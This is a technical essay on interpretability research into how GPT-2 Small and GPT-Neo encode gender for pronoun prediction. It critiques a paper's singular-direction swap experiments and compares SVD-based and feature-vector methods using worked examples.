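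A second table in the paper covers only a factor of 20, and its last column, which should give the change from the original logit difference, has two wrong values. It lists −21.38 for the masculine-only swap and −19.93 for the feminine-only swap, but subtracting the paper's own averages gives −20.68 and −30.43. The second error matters more because the printed values make the feminine directions look slightly weaker than the masculine ones, when they are about one and a half times as strong.

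### The asymmetry at a factor of 1

At natural strength, the full swap flips 66 of 79 "he" predictions but only 5 of 106 "she" predictions. This may mean that most of GPT-2 Small's evidence for "he" is in these few directions, while its evidence for "she" is spread more widely.

The procedure gives a reason to doubt this. It exchanges the same two averages on both kinds of prompt, so the vectors it adds have the same average length and point in opposite directions. They should shift the logit difference by about the same amount, but it falls by an average of 3.63 on masculine prompts and only 1.83 on feminine ones.

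The results for the larger factors suggest why. The added vector is proportional to the factor, so each unit increase in the factor should have about the same effect until the vector is large enough for the final layer normalisation to matter. The next table gives the change in logit difference per unit of the factor, calculated from the paper's averages.

| Step | All directions, masculine prompts | All directions, feminine prompts | Masculine directions, masculine prompts | Feminine directions, feminine prompts |
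|---|---|---|---|---|
| No swap to 1 | −3.63 | −1.83 | −1.93 | −0.79 |
| 1 to 2 | −2.72 | −2.74 | −1.04 | −1.70 |
| 2 to 5 | −2.66 | −2.71 | −1.03 | −1.70 |
| 5 to 10 | −2.43 | −2.50 | −1.01 | −1.66 |
| 10 to 15 | −2.04 | −2.07 | −0.98 | −1.54 |
| 15 to 20 | −1.63 | −1.62 | −0.93 | −1.37 |

Above a factor of 1, the full swap has almost the same effect on both kinds of prompt, as expected. The separate effects of the masculine and feminine directions also add up to the full swap's effect, as expected (1.04 + 1.70 = 2.74).

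Only the first row differs from what is expected, with the same extra shift of about 0.9 towards "she" in all four experiments. The preference for "he" therefore falls by about 0.9 more than expected on masculine prompts, and the preference for "she" falls by about 0.9 less on feminine prompts.

The swap can't produce this extra shift, because the factor multiplies everything the procedure adds. The most likely cause is that the code calculates the original and new scores differently, for example by including a bias in only one calculation. The paper doesn't mention the discrepancy.

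The new scores are more likely to be wrong, since the original ones presumably come straight from the model. At a factor of 1, removing the extra 0.9 would give averages of about −0.2 on masculine prompts and +0.1 on feminine prompts. The swap would then leave the model with almost no preference in either case, and most of the asymmetry would disappear.

If the original scores are the wrong ones, GPT-2 Small leans towards "she" more than the paper reports, by the same amount on every prompt. The asymmetry in flip rates would then be real but come from this general lean rather than from how the gendered directions work. Either way, the asymmetry is poor evidence that the model stores masculine and feminine information differently.

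### Half of the difference between the prompts

Comparing the averages at factors of 1 and 2 avoids the problem, because both contain the extra shift. By this comparison, the direct effect of the full swap is about 2.7 logits.

In the original model, the average preferences on masculine and feminine prompts are 5.4 logits apart (2.53 + 2.84). The gendered directions therefore directly supply about half of this difference. If there are indeed only four of them, this is an impressive result, and it supports the paper's argument better than the logit differences near −42 do.

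A swap at natural strength makes half of the evidence point to the wrong pronoun, while the other half still points to the right one. The two nearly cancel, so the swap doesn't reliably reverse the pronoun. The paper doesn't identify where the other half comes from. Other heads, the MLPs and the many weaker directions that the masks kept could all contribute.

### Differences between individual names

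At a factor of 1, all masculine prompts receive one set of activations in the swapped directions and all feminine prompts receive another, so these directions no longer carry information about the individual name. The standard deviation of the logit difference falls from 1.48 to 0.83 on masculine prompts, a 69% reduction in variance, and from 2.12 to 0.96 on feminine ones, a 79% reduction. GPT-2 Small is more confident about some names than others, and these few directions seem to carry much of that confidence.

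If the small deviations reported for the activations were standard deviations and not standard errors, the four directions together could change the logit difference by only about 0.15 from one typical name to the next. Amplification by a factor of 5 multiplies each prompt's deviation from the average by four and reverses its sign. Even then, the spread of the logit differences should not exceed about 1.6, but the paper reports 2.50 on masculine prompts and 4.08 on feminine ones. Differences in layer normalisation between prompts could add to the spread, but they would have to be large to explain the gap.

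A few unexpected flips suggest the same thing. The model originally predicted "he" on a small number of feminine prompts, possibly only six. Moving the activations to their masculine averages should have made "he" even more likely. But the full swap turned a third of these predictions into "she" at factors of 5 and above, and the feminine-only swap turned half of them at factors of 10 and above.

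This would make sense if some of the names already had activations beyond the masculine average, perhaps because they are also common names for boys. Moving such an activation back to the average would push the model towards "she", and a large factor would strengthen the push. But with the reported deviations, the masculine averages are at least 17 standard deviations from the feminine ones, so by Chebyshev's inequality none of the 156 prompts could have an activation beyond the masculine average.

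The published deviations are therefore almost certainly standard errors, so the activations for men's and women's names overlap and aren't linearly separable. But the overlap makes it more plausible that the activations play a causal role, because they apparently match the gender GPT-2 Small assigns to a name, even when the dataset labels it differently.

### What large factors add

A factor of 20 is equivalent to giving L10.H9.SV0 an activation near −18, which the model presumably never produces in this task. The amplified vector eventually makes up a large part of the residual stream, and the final layer normalisation then scales the whole stream down. This is probably why the full swap's effect per unit drops from 2.7 logits to 1.6.

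Causal interventions like this one push a model's internal representations away from their natural distribution, according to PaperNotes' summary of an ICLR 2026 paper, which distinguishes benign shifts from harmful ones. The shift is fairly benign here. Only the layer normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the swap, so an extreme vector can't cause strange behaviour in later heads or MLPs.

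Amplification can make an irrelevant direction look important. For L11.H7.SV0, the feminine direction that barely responds to the cue, a swap at natural strength would change the output by 0.4 units. At a factor of 20, the change would be 8.4 units, about the same as the natural change in L10.H9.SV0. If L11.H7.SV0 scores "she" well above "he", as its word list suggests, the amplified swap would shift the prediction considerably. An experimenter who tested only a factor of 20 might then conclude that the model uses this direction to tell Mary from David.

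### What the arithmetic guarantees

Some of the result follows from how the experimenters chose the directions. If a writing direction scores "she" above "he" and its activation is higher on feminine prompts, replacing the feminine activation with the masculine one must lower the preference for "she", apart from small effects of normalisation. The word lists and average activations therefore already implied which way the swap would shift the model's preference. With a large enough scaling factor, that shift will overcome any preference the model started with.

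Ahmad and colleagues also cite the partial swaps as evidence that the directions contribute additively. But additivity would be expected anyway, because the procedure adds the directions' vectors and applies a linear unembedding to the sum. At a factor of 20, the contributions are less than additive. The two partial swaps lower the logit difference by 20.7 and 30.4, or 51.1 in total, while the full swap lowers it by about 44 or 45.

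The 2.7-logit effect is informative because the size of the effect at natural strength isn't guaranteed. To judge whether it is large, we would need to compare it with the effects of swapping other directions, which the paper doesn't report. Its comparison with randomly chosen directions applies only to the learned masks.

Skipping such comparisons can lead researchers to unsupported conclusions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged the conclusions of a prize-winning paper on how language models represent concepts. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they showed that a random control can give similar results.

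Random directions would be a weak control for the pronoun swap. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 0.04, so a random vector would barely affect "she" relative to "he" unless it were very long. Other singular directions from the same heads would be stronger controls. So would directions that favour pronouns but have low masks, provided that the factor stayed at 1.

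Another useful control would be to replace each activation with the average for the *same* gender, which should leave the logit difference roughly unchanged. A shift of 0.9 towards "she" would make the fault in the calculation obvious. Running the code with a factor of 0 would be an even simpler check, since it should reproduce the original scores exactly.

It is also unclear how selective the swap is. Ahmad and colleagues argue that changing the right directions should alter the pronoun while leaving other computations intact, but they report only the logit difference and the flip rates. Their algorithm records the score of "they" too, but the results omit it. The directions also favour words such as "his", "her" and "herself", so a strong swap presumably changes many scores besides those of the two pronouns.

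### Only the direct path

The algorithm adds its vectors after the last layer, so no head or MLP processes them. The experiment therefore measures only the directions' direct effect on the output. This is close to direct logit attribution, except that it uses the difference between two activations instead of a head's whole output.

In the real model, the MLP in layer 10 and everything in layer 11 can use L10.H9's output. L9.H7's output is available to the MLP in layer 9 and everything in layers 10 and 11. These later components could amplify the gender signal or partly cancel it. A direct effect can even have the opposite sign to the total effect, as the student's results for L7.H3 and L9.H5 suggest.

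Ahmad and colleagues are inconsistent about how much the swap proves. In the appendix, they describe a "clear causal signal" and conclude that the directions directly control pronoun prediction. In the abstract, they say only that strong activation along certain directions suggests that meaningful computations take place in compact subspaces. In their limitations, they write that "disentangling true causal mediation from representational correlation remains an open challenge", and they suggest activation patching as a next step.

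Researchers could study this problem with patching, by changing the activation inside L10.H9 at a factor of 1 and letting the rest of the model run on the altered output. They could do the same for L9.H7 and L11.H8, then compare the total shift with the 2.7 logits from the direct path. If the total were much smaller, later layers would be compensating for the change. If it were much larger, those layers would also be using the gender signal, and the direct path would understate the directions' effect.

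## Whether singular vectors are the right units

The SVD selects directions by the size of the head's output, without any information about language. The first reading direction is the unit-length input that produces the head's longest output, and the first writing direction is the direction of that output. Each later pair is found the same way, among inputs perpendicular to all earlier reading directions. It isn't obvious why directions chosen this way should match the concepts a model uses.

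Any 65 independent directions in a GPT-2 Small head's output space could reproduce the head's output exactly, so the fact that the singular directions do so is little evidence that they are the right units. Ahmad and colleagues assume that singular directions correspond to interpretable steps in the model's computation and acknowledge that "this assumption lacks formal justification". They add that a task may depend on weaker directions or on more complex interactions.

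### How the SVD can mix two concepts

Consider a head that writes a "he" vector, h, after a man's name and a "she" vector, s, after a woman's name. Both vectors have length one, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. Some overlap is plausible, since the two words occur in similar sentences. If the head reads the two cues along perpendicular directions, we can write its matrix with one row for each cue:

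| | column 1 | column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine cue (writes h) | 0.894 | 0.447 |
| Feminine cue (writes s) | 0.894 | −0.447 |

The SVD returns the sum and the difference of h and s, each scaled to length one. It can't return h and s themselves because its writing directions must be perpendicular.

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Writing direction | (1, 0), along h + s | (0, 1), along h − s |
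| Singular value | √(1 + 0.6) = 1.26 | √(1 − 0.6) = 0.63 |
| Activation after a man's name | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Activation after a woman's name | 0.71 | −0.71 |

We built this head from a "he" concept and a "she" concept. A researcher who saw only the SVD would probably describe a strong pronoun concept and a weaker gender concept. That description is also accurate, and it may be more convenient for studying pronoun choice, because if the unembedding vectors for "he" and "she" point along h and s, only the gender direction affects the logit difference.

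The four main gendered directions in GPT-2 Small behave like the second direction here, with activations of opposite sign after men's and women's names. This would happen if the model had a single gender concept, but also if it had separate "he" and "she" vectors and the SVD took their difference. We can't tell from the average activations which is true.

The result also depends on the strengths of the two vectors. If the head wrote h at twice the strength of s, the singular values would be 2.10 and 0.76. The first writing direction would be almost the same as h, with a cosine of 0.99. The second would have a cosine of only 0.72 with s, because it would exclude most of what s shares with h. The SVD recovers both vectors exactly only if the two cues are perpendicular, the two written vectors are perpendicular, and their strengths differ.

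### Why training might produce alignment

Training may create roughly these conditions. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) tested this in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, using a toy network in which they could directly observe "features", their term for concepts that the model represents as vectors.

The toy network had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Each token was a sum of the features present in it, weighted by their strengths. The researchers trained the network to recover those strengths from the token, and trained one attention head to attend from tokens containing one chosen feature to tokens containing another.

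Without the head, the features formed ten pairs of opposites, one pair per dimension. With the head, the two chosen features became perpendicular to the other 18, and the head's QK matrix developed a single large singular value. The corresponding left singular vector pointed along one chosen feature, and the right singular vector pointed along the other.

Theorem 1 in the paper describes this case:

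u₁ ∝ Σ_X⁻¹x₁ and v₁ ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹y₁

Here x₁ is the feature the head needs in the query token, and y₁ is the one it needs in the attended token. Σ_X equals XXᵀ, where the columns of X are all the features that can occur in the query token, and Σ_Y is the equivalent for the attended token. Multiplying by the inverse corrects for overlap with other features, so the head doesn't respond to them. If the features are evenly spread over all dimensions, the correction changes only the length, and the singular vectors match the features exactly.

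If the features aren't orthogonal, the singular vectors match them imperfectly. Suppose a two-dimensional space contains only a "man's name" feature and a "woman's name" feature, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. The theorem predicts a singular vector that is perpendicular to the "woman's name" feature and has a cosine of 0.8 with the "man's name" feature. This vector detects men's names well, but it isn't the one the model uses to represent them.

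The theorem is also less surprising than it sounds, because its proof uses the matrix with these singular vectors to generate the target attention pattern, then shows that training recovers the same matrix. The simulations are more convincing evidence because their target depended only on the features' strengths.

### Several features at once

Since singular vectors are perpendicular, several features can align with them only if those features are nearly perpendicular too. Franco and colleagues trained a larger network with 100 features in 50 dimensions and gave the head 20 pairs to detect. All 40 features aligned with singular vectors.

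In a smaller run with four pairs, the strongest pair aligned first. Its left singular vector reached its final position after about 1,500 training steps, while the next one kept moving until about step 4,000. The feature for the second pair then shifted abruptly. According to the researchers, the singular vectors move because this improves attention, while the features move apart because overlapping features are harder to recover. They proved a version of the second effect for two pairs.

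When the head had more pairs to detect than dimensions, the weakest pairs shared the smallest singular direction, and most other directions still matched one feature each. The head couldn't distinguish the features that shared a direction.

In all these experiments by Franco and colleagues, each pair had a different target strength. This matters because the SVD returns neither of two overlapping vectors when their strengths are equal, as in the example with "he" and "she". The simulations therefore don't show what would happen to two equally important pronouns.

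Real features are also much less evenly spread than the theory requires. Theorem 2 guarantees approximate alignment only if a measure of unevenness is below 0.5. Franco and colleagues estimated this measure for GPT-2 Small using the directions found by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split a model's activations into many candidate features. Their estimates were between 10 and 55, so the guarantee doesn't apply to this model.

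They reply that features can align with singular vectors even without the guarantee. In a toy network with features fixed at similar levels of unevenness, the average cosine between a feature and its best-matching singular vector stayed above 0.75. But this measure takes the best match among ten perpendicular vectors, and a random direction in ten dimensions would average about 0.61, so a score of 0.75 indicates alignment that is better than chance but loose.

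### Testing the theory in GPT-2 and Pythia

In a real model, we don't know the features in advance, so researchers need an indirect test. The attention score of a query token q and an attended token k is a sum with one term for each singular direction of the QK matrix:

qᵀΩk = Σᵢ σᵢ(q·uᵢ)(vᵢ·k)

where Ω is the QK matrix. If each feature aligns with one singular vector, and only a few relevant features are present, only a few terms should be large. This is called sparse attention decomposition.

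Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found this pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used 256 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". For heads that put more than half their attention on one token, they counted the terms needed to account for the score. The count was usually 20 or fewer out of 64, and often 2 or 3. It was also small on 256 unrelated passages of text.

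The exceptions were consistent with what the heads do. L4.H11, which attends to the previous token, mainly used one direction. L3.H0, which detects repeated tokens, used many directions, as we would expect of a head that has to compare whole tokens.

The later paper by Franco and colleagues repeated the test on 12 heads and one prompt during the training of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size. By the end of training, 1 to 4 directions were typically enough to account for a head's preference for the token it attended to. The largest terms sometimes came from the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result.

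These counts can exaggerate sparsity because positive and negative terms cancel. If four terms are 5, −4, 3 and −2, they sum to 2, and the first term alone exceeds that. Both papers' methods would count only one direction, although all four matter.

Franco and colleagues also used a measure that avoids this problem. It divides the square of the terms' average absolute value by the average of their squares, which gives 1 when all the terms are the same size and close to 0 when one is much larger than the rest. The four terms above score 0.91, so they aren't sparse. The heads in Pythia became sparser during training by this measure too. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values the same.

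The rotation shows that the singular vectors are better units than random ones, but not that they are the best, since directions that aren't perpendicular might give an even sparser description. Franco and Crovella expect a feature to correspond to a small combination of a head's singular vectors more often than to a single one. A head could then detect more features than it has dimensions.

### Whether the theory applies to OV matrices

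Franco and colleagues define a head's singular vectors as those of its QK matrix, which determines where the head attends. Their theorems and tests do not cover the OV matrix, which determines what the head writes, so their theory does not directly support the gendered directions in L9.H7, L10.H9 and L11.H8.

Part of the argument does carry over. If a head should write a vector y whenever a feature x₁ is present and nothing for any other feature, the best least-squares OV matrix is (Σ_X⁻¹x₁)yᵀ. It reads along the same corrected version of the feature as in Theorem 1 and writes along y.

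The toy network's case with several features is harder to extend to attention heads. In the toy network, features could move apart because nothing required them to overlap. A head that writes towards "he" on some prompts and "she" on others depends on the unembedding vectors of those words, which the rest of the model also uses. If the unembedding vectors overlap, the vectors the head writes may overlap too. The head could instead write only the difference between the two unembedding vectors, which would need just one singular direction.

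The evidence from real models is also partly circular. Franco and colleagues leave directly examining features in real models to other work, and cite Ahmad and colleagues among the studies that found singular directions interpretable. Some of those findings concern QK directions. In L9.H6, for example, one direction gives names an average score of +3.52 and action words such as "went" and "gave" an average of −4.44. If these findings are used to support the theory, the theory can't also count as independent confirmation of them.

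### Communication through OV directions

*Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) provides more direct evidence about OV matrices, using the same task of choosing between Mary and John in GPT-2 Small. Earlier research had found that four "inhibition" heads in layers 7 and 8 make L9.H9, which copies a name to the output, attend less to the repeated name.

Merullo and colleagues looked for this connection in the weights. Their composition score multiplies an earlier head's OV matrix by a later head's QK matrix and measures the size of the product relative to the sizes of the two matrices. A high score means the later head reads from the directions the earlier one writes to. The scores were too noisy to separate known connections from random ones when whole OV matrices were used, but the connections became clear with single singular directions. For example, L8.H6.SV2 scored five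 standard deviations above the average direction in its head.

Deleting the highest-scoring direction from an inhibition head generally reduced L9.H9's preference for attending to the correct name by 7–14%, although doing this in L7.H3 had little effect. When the researchers kept only the highest-scoring direction in each inhibition head, the preference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. It fell to 0.04 when they kept only the direction with the largest singular value. A direction's singular value is therefore a poor guide to its importance here, as it is for L11.H7.SV0 in the pronoun task.

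Replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of one writing direction made L9.H9 avoid attending to either the first name or the second, depending on the multiple. Multiples of other directions didn't have this effect.

Merullo and colleagues swapped the activations of their inhibition directions between prompts. This removed 97.5% of the model's preference for the correct name and reversed its choice 35% of the time. In earlier work, a vector trained for this purpose achieved 111.5% and 45.1%. The singular directions, which come from the weights alone, did nearly as well as the trained vector but weren't optimal.

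These results make it more plausible that OV singular vectors are useful units, but don't show that this is true of every signal. L3.H0 needed two directions to pass on whether a token was a duplicate. Merullo and colleagues found no direction that stood out in a connection through which one head affects the keys of another. They also relied on previous research to know which heads to examine, and none of their experiments involved gender.

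### When singular values are close

Even if a head does use two perpendicular vectors, the SVD may not separate them reliably. Take the "their" and "his" directions in L9.H7, with singular values of 9.23 and 8.87. Suppose that a small change to the weights made the input for "their" also write 0.11 units along "his", and the input for "his" also write 0.11 units along "their". The singular vectors would rotate by an angle θ, where

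tan 2θ = 2 × 0.11 / (9.23 − 8.87)

This gives a rotation of about 16 degrees, although the change is only about 1% of either singular value. The same change would rotate the two feminine directions in L10.H9, whose singular values are 1.28 apart, by about 5 degrees. The possible rotation is larger when the change is larger or the singular values are closer together. Franco and colleagues use a theorem of this kind, by Wedin, to prove approximate alignment.

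A rotation of this size would explain why the plural direction responds to gender, and it might not be visible in the word lists. The rotated direction would be 0.96 times the "their" vector plus 0.28 times the "his" vector, so plural words would probably still fill the top of its list.

GPT-2's weights are fixed, so repeating the SVD gives the same directions each time, apart from their arbitrary signs. But the exact directions depend on details of the weights that hardly affect what the head does. A little further training could rotate the "his" direction towards the "their" direction without noticeably changing the model's predictions. The plane containing both directions is more stable if their singular values are well separated from the others, so it may be safer to study L9.H7's two directions together.

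Directions further down the ranking may be even less stable. In L11.H8, the singular value falls from 6.52 at SV6 to 4.32 at SV23, an average of 0.13 per step. The masculine direction L11.H8.SV6 may therefore be closer in singular value to its neighbours than the two directions in L9.H7 are to each other.

### How layer normalisation changes the directions

The SVD also depends on how researchers handle the gains in layer normalisation, although this choice doesn't change the head's output. Layer normalisation rescales the residual stream, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. Researchers can leave this multiplication as a separate step or fold it into the OV matrix by multiplying each row by its gain.

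In the example with "he" and "she", suppose the gain is 2 for the masculine cue and 1 for the feminine cue. If we leave the gains separate, the matrix is unchanged and the SVD returns the sum and difference of h and s, so the head seems to have a pronoun direction and a gender direction. If we fold the gains into the matrix, the first row doubles, the singular values become 2.10 and 0.76, and the first writing direction is almost exactly h. The head then seems to have a "he" direction and a remainder.

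Neither version is more correct. They differ in whether they measure the length of inputs before or after the gains. Handling biases involves a similar choice. The constant 1 in Ahmad and colleagues' input could just as well be 10 if they divided the bias row by 10, but the singular directions would then change.

Papers differ in these choices. Franco and Crovella fold in the biases and the layer normalisation weights. Ahmad and colleagues get 65 directions after adding the biases, whereas Merullo and colleagues describe OV matrices with 64. A label such as L10.H9.SV0 therefore may not refer to exactly the same vector in different papers. Recomputing the eight gendered and plural directions with and without the layer normalisation weights would show how much this matters. If, without those weights, L10.H9 still had a direction that favours "she" and has activations of opposite sign for Mary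 and David, that direction would be less likely to be a product of the scaling.

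## Working backwards from the difference between "she" and "he"

Singular directions depend on a head's whole matrix, most of which may have nothing to do with pronouns. Dunefsky and Cohan (2024), in *Observable Propagation*, instead choose an output to explain, such as the score of "she" minus the score of "he", and calculate which input direction makes a head change it. This gives one vector per head, which they call a feature vector and calculate from the weights alone, apart from a correction for layer normalisation.

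### From an output to an input direction

Let n be a vector with one entry per vocabulary token: 1 for "she", −1 for "he" and 0 for everything else. The dot product of the logits and n is the logit difference. Dunefsky and Cohan call any weighted sum of logits an observable. An observable can involve more than two tokens, for example "she" and "her" minus "he" and "him".

If r is the final residual stream and W_U is the unembedding matrix, the logit difference is r·(W_U n), ignoring the final layer normalisation. The vector W_U n is the unembedding vector for "she" minus the one for "he". A head adds νW to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the logit difference is

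νW W_U n = ν·f, where f = W W_U n

Here f is the feature vector, and biases only add a constant. Dunefsky and Cohan use column vectors, so their formula has the matrices transposed. If an input is perpendicular to f, the head may still write a long vector, but that vector doesn't directly affect the choice between "she" and "he".

Gender information can also pass through two heads. Suppose head A writes to a position and a later head B attends to that position. A's output then goes through B's OV matrix before it reaches the unembedding, so the feature vector for the whole path is

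f_AB = W_A W_B W_U n

Head B has to read the direction W_B W_U n. Multiplying this direction by W_A gives the direction that head A has to read to write what B reads. Each additional head in the chain adds one more multiplication. This method covers indirect routes that Ahmad and colleagues' activation swap left out.

### Which singular directions count

Writing W as its SVD gives

f = Σₖ σₖ (vₖ·W_U n) uₖ

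The feature vector is therefore a weighted sum of the head's reading directions. Each weight is the direction's singular value times the gap between "she" and "he" in the direction's token projection. A direction matters for this task only if this product is large.

The toy matrix from earlier has two singular directions. With (0.1, 0.3) for "she" and (0.2, −0.1) for "he", W_U n is (−0.1, 0.4).

| | First direction | Second direction |
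|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 10 | 5 |
| Pronoun contrast | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Weight | 4 | −0.5 |
| Reading direction | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Weight × reading direction | (2.4, 3.2) | (−0.4, 0.3) |

The sum is f = (2.0, 3.5). Its dot products with the inputs (1, 2) and (2, −1) are 9.0 and 0.5, the same totals as when we added the two parts separately.

Now suppose the contrasts were 0.03 and 0.4. The weights would be 0.3 and 2.0, so f would point almost entirely along the second reading direction, even though its singular value is half that of the first.

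Calculating f for L10.H9 in GPT-2 Small would combine the head's two feminine directions into one reading direction, but it would require the pronoun contrasts, which Ahmad and colleagues don't report.

The feature vector f is also less sensitive to close singular values. In the earlier example for L9.H7, a small change in the weights rotated the "their" and "his" directions by about 16 degrees. If only the "his" vector affects the choice between "he" and "she", the same change rotates f by about 0.7 degrees.

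But f describes only the head's effect on one output. To study plurals, we would have to calculate another vector. The method also returns a vector for any pair of words, including pairs that nobody would expect a head to distinguish. So the existence of a "she"–"he" vector isn't evidence that the model represents gender, and we need to see how the head behaves on real names.

### Pronouns in GPT-Neo

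Dunefsky and Cohan tested the method on GPT-Neo-1.3B, which has 24 layers of 16 heads and a 2,048-dimensional residual stream. An earlier post, *Automatically Finding Feature Vectors in the OV Circuits of Transformers*, gives preliminary results for 10 men's and 10 women's names. The prompts for subject pronouns were tag questions such as "So, Clara really is a great friend, isn't". Those for object pronouns had the form "What do I think about Clara? Well, to be honest, I love", where the model chooses between "her" and "him".

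The length, or norm, of a head's feature vector gives a first guess at the head's importance, because if we know nothing about the inputs, we should expect a longer vector to have a larger effect. The post compared these norms with the effect, in logits, of patching each head.

| Head | Norm, "she"–"he" | Patching effect | Norm, "her"–"him" | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L18.H11 | 237.3 | not in top four | 157.0 | not in top four |
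| L17.H14 | 236.2 | 4.79 | 159.2 | 3.56 |
| L13.H11 | 186.4 | 4.55 | 144.9 | 2.13 |
| L15.H13 | 145.4 | 1.08 | 112.3 | 3.07 |

These four heads have the largest norms for both tasks, and they include the three heads with the largest patching effects. Four heads picked at random from the model's 384 would include all three about once in 2.3 million tries.

The norms are much less useful for estimating the size of an effect. In the subject task, L13.H11 has 1.3 times the norm of L15.H13 but 4.2 times the effect. In the object task, L15.H13 has the larger effect. Part of the mismatch may be because patching measures a head's total effect, while these norms cover only the direct path.

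L18.H11 is a false positive. It has the largest norm for subject pronouns, but patching it has little effect. *Observable Propagation* also reports a high norm and a low effect for this head. The post's author suspects that L18.H11 doesn't attend to the tokens that contain the relevant information. Alternatively, it may attend to the name but read nearly the same amount of f from men's and women's names, as L11.H7.SV0 does in GPT-2 Small. Measuring how much L18.H11 attends to the name would help distinguish these explanations.

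### The same directions for "she" and "her"

The "she"–"he" and "her"–"him" vectors initially have a cosine similarity of only 0.57. Multiplying both by a head's OV matrix raises the similarity to 0.99 in L17.H14, 0.98 in L15.H13 and 0.94 in L13.H11. A random matrix would usually leave it near 0.57, so these heads apparently respond to gender, which the two contrasts share, and mostly discard the difference between subject and object pronouns.

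Dunefsky and Cohan use a second measure to predict how strongly two outputs move together. The coupling coefficient from feature vector f₁ to feature vector f₂ is

C(f₁, f₂) = (f₁·f₂) / ‖f₁‖²

If an input's dot product with f₁ is k, its expected dot product with f₂ is k × C(f₁, f₂). The proof assumes that inputs of a given length are equally likely to point in any direction, apart from the fixed dot product with f₁. For L17.H14, the coefficient from subject to object pronouns is 0.67, so an input that directly favours "she" over "he" by 1 logit through this head should favour "her" over "him" by about 0.67 logits.

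The prediction worked well in the post's data, even though real inputs don't point in random directions. The best-fitting line between the two dot products had a slope of 0.68 in L17.H14 (predicted 0.67), 0.79 in L15.H13 (predicted 0.77) and 0.76 in L13.H11 (predicted 0.74). The fit was loosest in L13.H11, where the two feature vectors are least similar.

### How many singular vectors the task needs

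The post also compared the subject-pronoun vectors with the singular vectors of the same three heads. Singular vectors are perpendicular, so the square of each cosine is the share of the feature vector's squared length that lies along that singular vector. The last column is the sum of the shares for the five best matches.

| Head | Best match | Second-best match | Share in best match | Share in top five |
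|---|---|---|---|---|
| L15.H13 | SV0 (0.947) | SV1 (0.125) | 90% | 93% |
| L17.H14 | SV1 (0.817) | SV3 (0.473) | 67% | 99% |
| L13.H11 | SV4 (0.647) | SV3 (0.584) | 42% | 95% |

A single singular direction describes L15.H13 well but L13.H11 poorly. But in all three heads, five of the 128 possible directions contain at least 93% of the feature vector. The SVD therefore seems to narrow the search to a few directions, even where no single direction matches the task.

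In L13.H11, the feature vectors for subject and object pronouns have a cosine of 0.94, and both are spread over SV2, SV3 and SV4. The best match is SV4 for subject pronouns and SV3 for object pronouns. Because SV3 and SV4 are perpendicular, looking only at the best match could mislead us into thinking that the head uses unrelated information for the two tasks. If the three directions have similar singular values, the SVD may have mixed them, but the post doesn't give the values.

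This is a reason to be careful with the list of eight directions in GPT-2 Small. A head could strongly affect pronouns through several directions, none of which has a clearly gendered word list.

### From pronouns to occupations

Dunefsky and Cohan also asked whether GPT-Neo uses the same information to predict an occupation from a name as it does to predict a pronoun. The earlier post had used prompts such as "My friend Clara is an excellent" with two contrasts. The first was "actress" minus "actor", where gender is part of the word's meaning, and the second was "nurse" minus "programmer", where a preference reflects a stereotype.

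For individual heads, the feature vectors for these two contrasts weren't very similar. The highest cosine was 0.49, in L15.H13, and several heads had cosines below −0.75. The vectors for chains of heads could be more similar. The "actress"–"actor" vector along L6.H6 → L15.H13 → L17.H14 had a cosine of 0.95 with the "nurse"–"programmer" vector along L6.H6 → L15.H13 → L21.H13, compared with −0.06 for L6.H6 alone.

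The high cosine is weaker evidence than it looks. Both paths start with the same two heads, and if the product of those heads' matrices has one dominant singular value, almost any two contrasts sent through them will become nearly parallel vectors. The model also has more than 8 million three-head paths, so some pairs may be similar by chance. A useful control would be to send an unrelated contrast, such as "Monday" minus "Tuesday", through the same heads. If its vector also had a cosine near 0.95 or −0.95 with the others, the similarity would have little to do with gender.

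Dunefsky and Cohan also searched The Pile, a large collection of text, for the tokens that most strongly activate the feature vector for L6.H6. These include names that follow the title "Dame", as in "Dame Elisabeth Frink". "Dame" is a woman's title, so this supports the view that the vector represents gender. It also suggests that the head can respond to more than the common first names in the test prompts.

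The appendix to *Observable Propagation* prints two lists of the 30 most activating tokens that are identical, including the scores. Two different feature vectors would almost certainly give different scores even if they ranked the tokens in the same order, so one list is probably a copying error. The lists therefore aren't independent evidence that two tasks respond to the same words.

Dunefsky and Cohan report that experiments on artificial and natural text support their conclusion that pronouns and occupations share features. This is consistent with the overlap between factual gender and stereotypes that Veloso and Schütze found in Llama. Individual heads can still link the two differently. In L17.H6, the coupling coefficient from "nurse"–"programmer" to "actress"–"actor" is −0.52, so an input that favours "nurse" through this head tends to count against "actress".

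The post used this negative coupling to try to reduce the stereotype without weakening the model's knowledge of grammatical gender. Adding −300 times the L17.H6 vector at one token lowered the preference for "nurse" over "programmer" by 3.6 logits and raised the preference for "actress" over "actor" by 2.8. The author found the heads and multipliers partly by trial and error, so the result needs testing on new prompts. It still suggests that the stereotype and grammatical gender are separable in some parts of the network.

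### What layer normalisation does to the vector

Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the residual stream's entries before rescaling the stream. The rescaling isn't linear, so Dunefsky and Cohan replace it with a linear approximation around a typical input.

Apart from the gains, this approximation removes the parts of the feature vector that point along the input and along the vector of all ones, then rescales what is left. Two random directions in 2,048 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so there is usually little to remove. Theorem 1 in the paper makes this precise. If the feature vector is random and the residual stream has d ≥ 8 dimensions, the average angle of rotation is less than

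2 arccos √(1 − 1/(d − 1))

For GPT-Neo, the bound is about 2.5 degrees.

Dunefsky and Cohan acknowledge that feature vectors aren't random. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the residual stream would rotate by about 17 degrees. They therefore measured the change for the feature vectors in their comparison with probes. The lowest cosine between the versions of a vector calculated with and without layer normalisation was 0.998, a rotation of about 4 degrees. This is more than the theorem's 2.5 degrees, but the theorem limits only the average rotation of random vectors.

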